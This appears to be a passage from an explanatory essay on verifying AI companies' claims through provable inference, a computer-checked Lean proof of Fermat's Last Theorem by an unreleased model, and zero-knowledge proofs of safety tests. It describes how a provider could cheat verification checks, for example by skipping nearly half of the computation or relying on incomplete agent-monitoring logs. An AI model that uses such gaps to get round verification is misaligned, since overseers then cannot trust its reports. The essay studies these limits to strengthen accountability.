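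At that price, a provider would probably prove only a sample of its replies. Proving one request in a thousand would add 7% to 9.5% to its GPU costs. Suppose a dishonest provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, and a customer demands proofs for 50 past replies chosen at random. The chance that all 50 came from the right model is about 0.5%. The check works because the customer can choose which replies to test after the provider has sent them.

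FlashProve can't yet do this for a commercial service. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) reports that the system handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than customers use, and that each proof checks a single token. It also requires the model to always choose the most likely next token, whereas commercial services usually allow some randomness.

Liang Song, an independent researcher, raises a more basic objection in *FlashProve-Next* (2026). FlashProve works on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies serve models that use rounded decimals. Song argues that the two versions' outputs diverge on long texts, or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. An honest provider might then be unable to prove that a genuine reply came from its model.

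Song proposes a rival system that records the real calculation and proves randomly chosen pieces of it. This avoids the whole-number version but tolerates more cheating. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheats are cruder, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes every piece wrong. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would raise the number of sampled pieces from 315 to 2,073 and require about 6.6 times as much work to prove them.

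Bugs are also a risk, as with Google's proof. Anthropic's team proved that the protocol is sound using Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the code people run all match.

If somebody solves these problems, provable inference would settle some of the earlier disputes. Some people who disagreed about Mythos Preview had tested different versions under the same name, and a published fingerprint would have shown this. Provable inference could also reveal hidden limits like those Anthropic put on Claude Fable 5, because a secretly weakened answer would have failed a check against the customer's original request and the unaltered weights. Anthropic could still have published the fingerprint of a weaker model, so an outside evaluator would need to test the model behind the fingerprint.

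Constantin adds that regulators could use such proofs to check that a company's chips are running approved models. A proof would show that an approved model gave a particular answer, but it wouldn't rule out an unapproved model running on the chips next to it. The regulator would also need a reliable count of the chips and of the work they had done.

### Judging a model by what it makes

A company can withhold a model and still publish something the model produced. In August 2026, an unreleased Anthropic model wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages that took mathematicians months to verify. The model translated the argument into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, in 11 days. SiliconANGLE says mathematicians had expected this to take several years.

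The proof in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* has 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. That is too much for anyone to read, but a computer checks the steps, so a sceptic needs to read only the final statement and the assumptions. The paper states that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders for missing steps. The code is public, so anyone can confirm this without access to the model.

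Readers still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in English. Members of the Lean community (2026) discussed a website where AI had apparently solved a research problem by the mathematician Ben Green. The code had actually proved a trivial bound already in the literature, which somebody had labelled as open research. Another member warned that people can write Lean code that appears to prove a theorem but doesn't. Fermat's Last Theorem is a good test partly because its statement is so short, which makes it easier to check.

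The finished proof, 13 million lines long, contains no record of who did what, so it could have come from a model working alone or from one helped by a hundred experts. DAPLab built Prove2Me, a platform that divides a large proof into pieces for people and AI agents, and says the platform made the Fermat result possible. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's first attempt failed and that the breakthrough came after Claude got access to Prove2Me, with only limited high-level guidance from people. Claude also had Wiles's argument to follow, and Anthropic credits mathematicians' years of work on methods for encoding such a proof. Outsiders know about the failed attempt and the platform because the people involved disclosed them.

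Publishing only successes also hides the failures. A company that solves five of 1,000 problems can publish the same five proofs as a company that tries only five and solves them all. To let others check its success rate, a company could publish the list of problems, or a hash of the list, before the model starts.

This method suits mathematics because a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is harmless. It is harder to use for the most dangerous abilities, because what they produce is itself hazardous. A model that breaks into software, for example, produces exploits, which a company can't safely publish until somebody has fixed the flaws.

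### Why broad claims escape

These methods work on claims that a computer can test, but "the risk is low" is a forecast about what a model and millions of people will do. No existing program can calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a model's weights.

A company could still prove some of the narrower claims behind the forecast. For example, to show that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, it could seal a list of 3,000 dangerous requests, put them to the model and publish a zero-knowledge proof that the model refused every one. The public would never see the requests, and the company couldn't quietly replace the hard ones after the test.

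The 3,000 requests wouldn't be a random sample of the dangerous requests the model will get, because attackers keep changing their wording until something works. Even if they were, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the model fails on fewer than about one in 1,000. If people made 100,000 such requests a year, that would still allow up to 100 failures. An expert has to judge whether the list was hard enough and how much damage one failure could do. If the list is too dangerous to publish, the expert has to see it in confidence, as METR does with Anthropic's internal evidence.

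A proof also relies on the records the company supplies. A company could prove that its monitoring software had checked every entry in a log of its AI agents' actions, but not that the log was complete. Outside reviewers who can interview staff and inspect the systems have a better chance of noticing that something is missing.

The company also chooses which precise claims to prove. Anthropic said in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. A zero-knowledge proof of that statement could have passed every check without showing readers how close to two the private estimate was.
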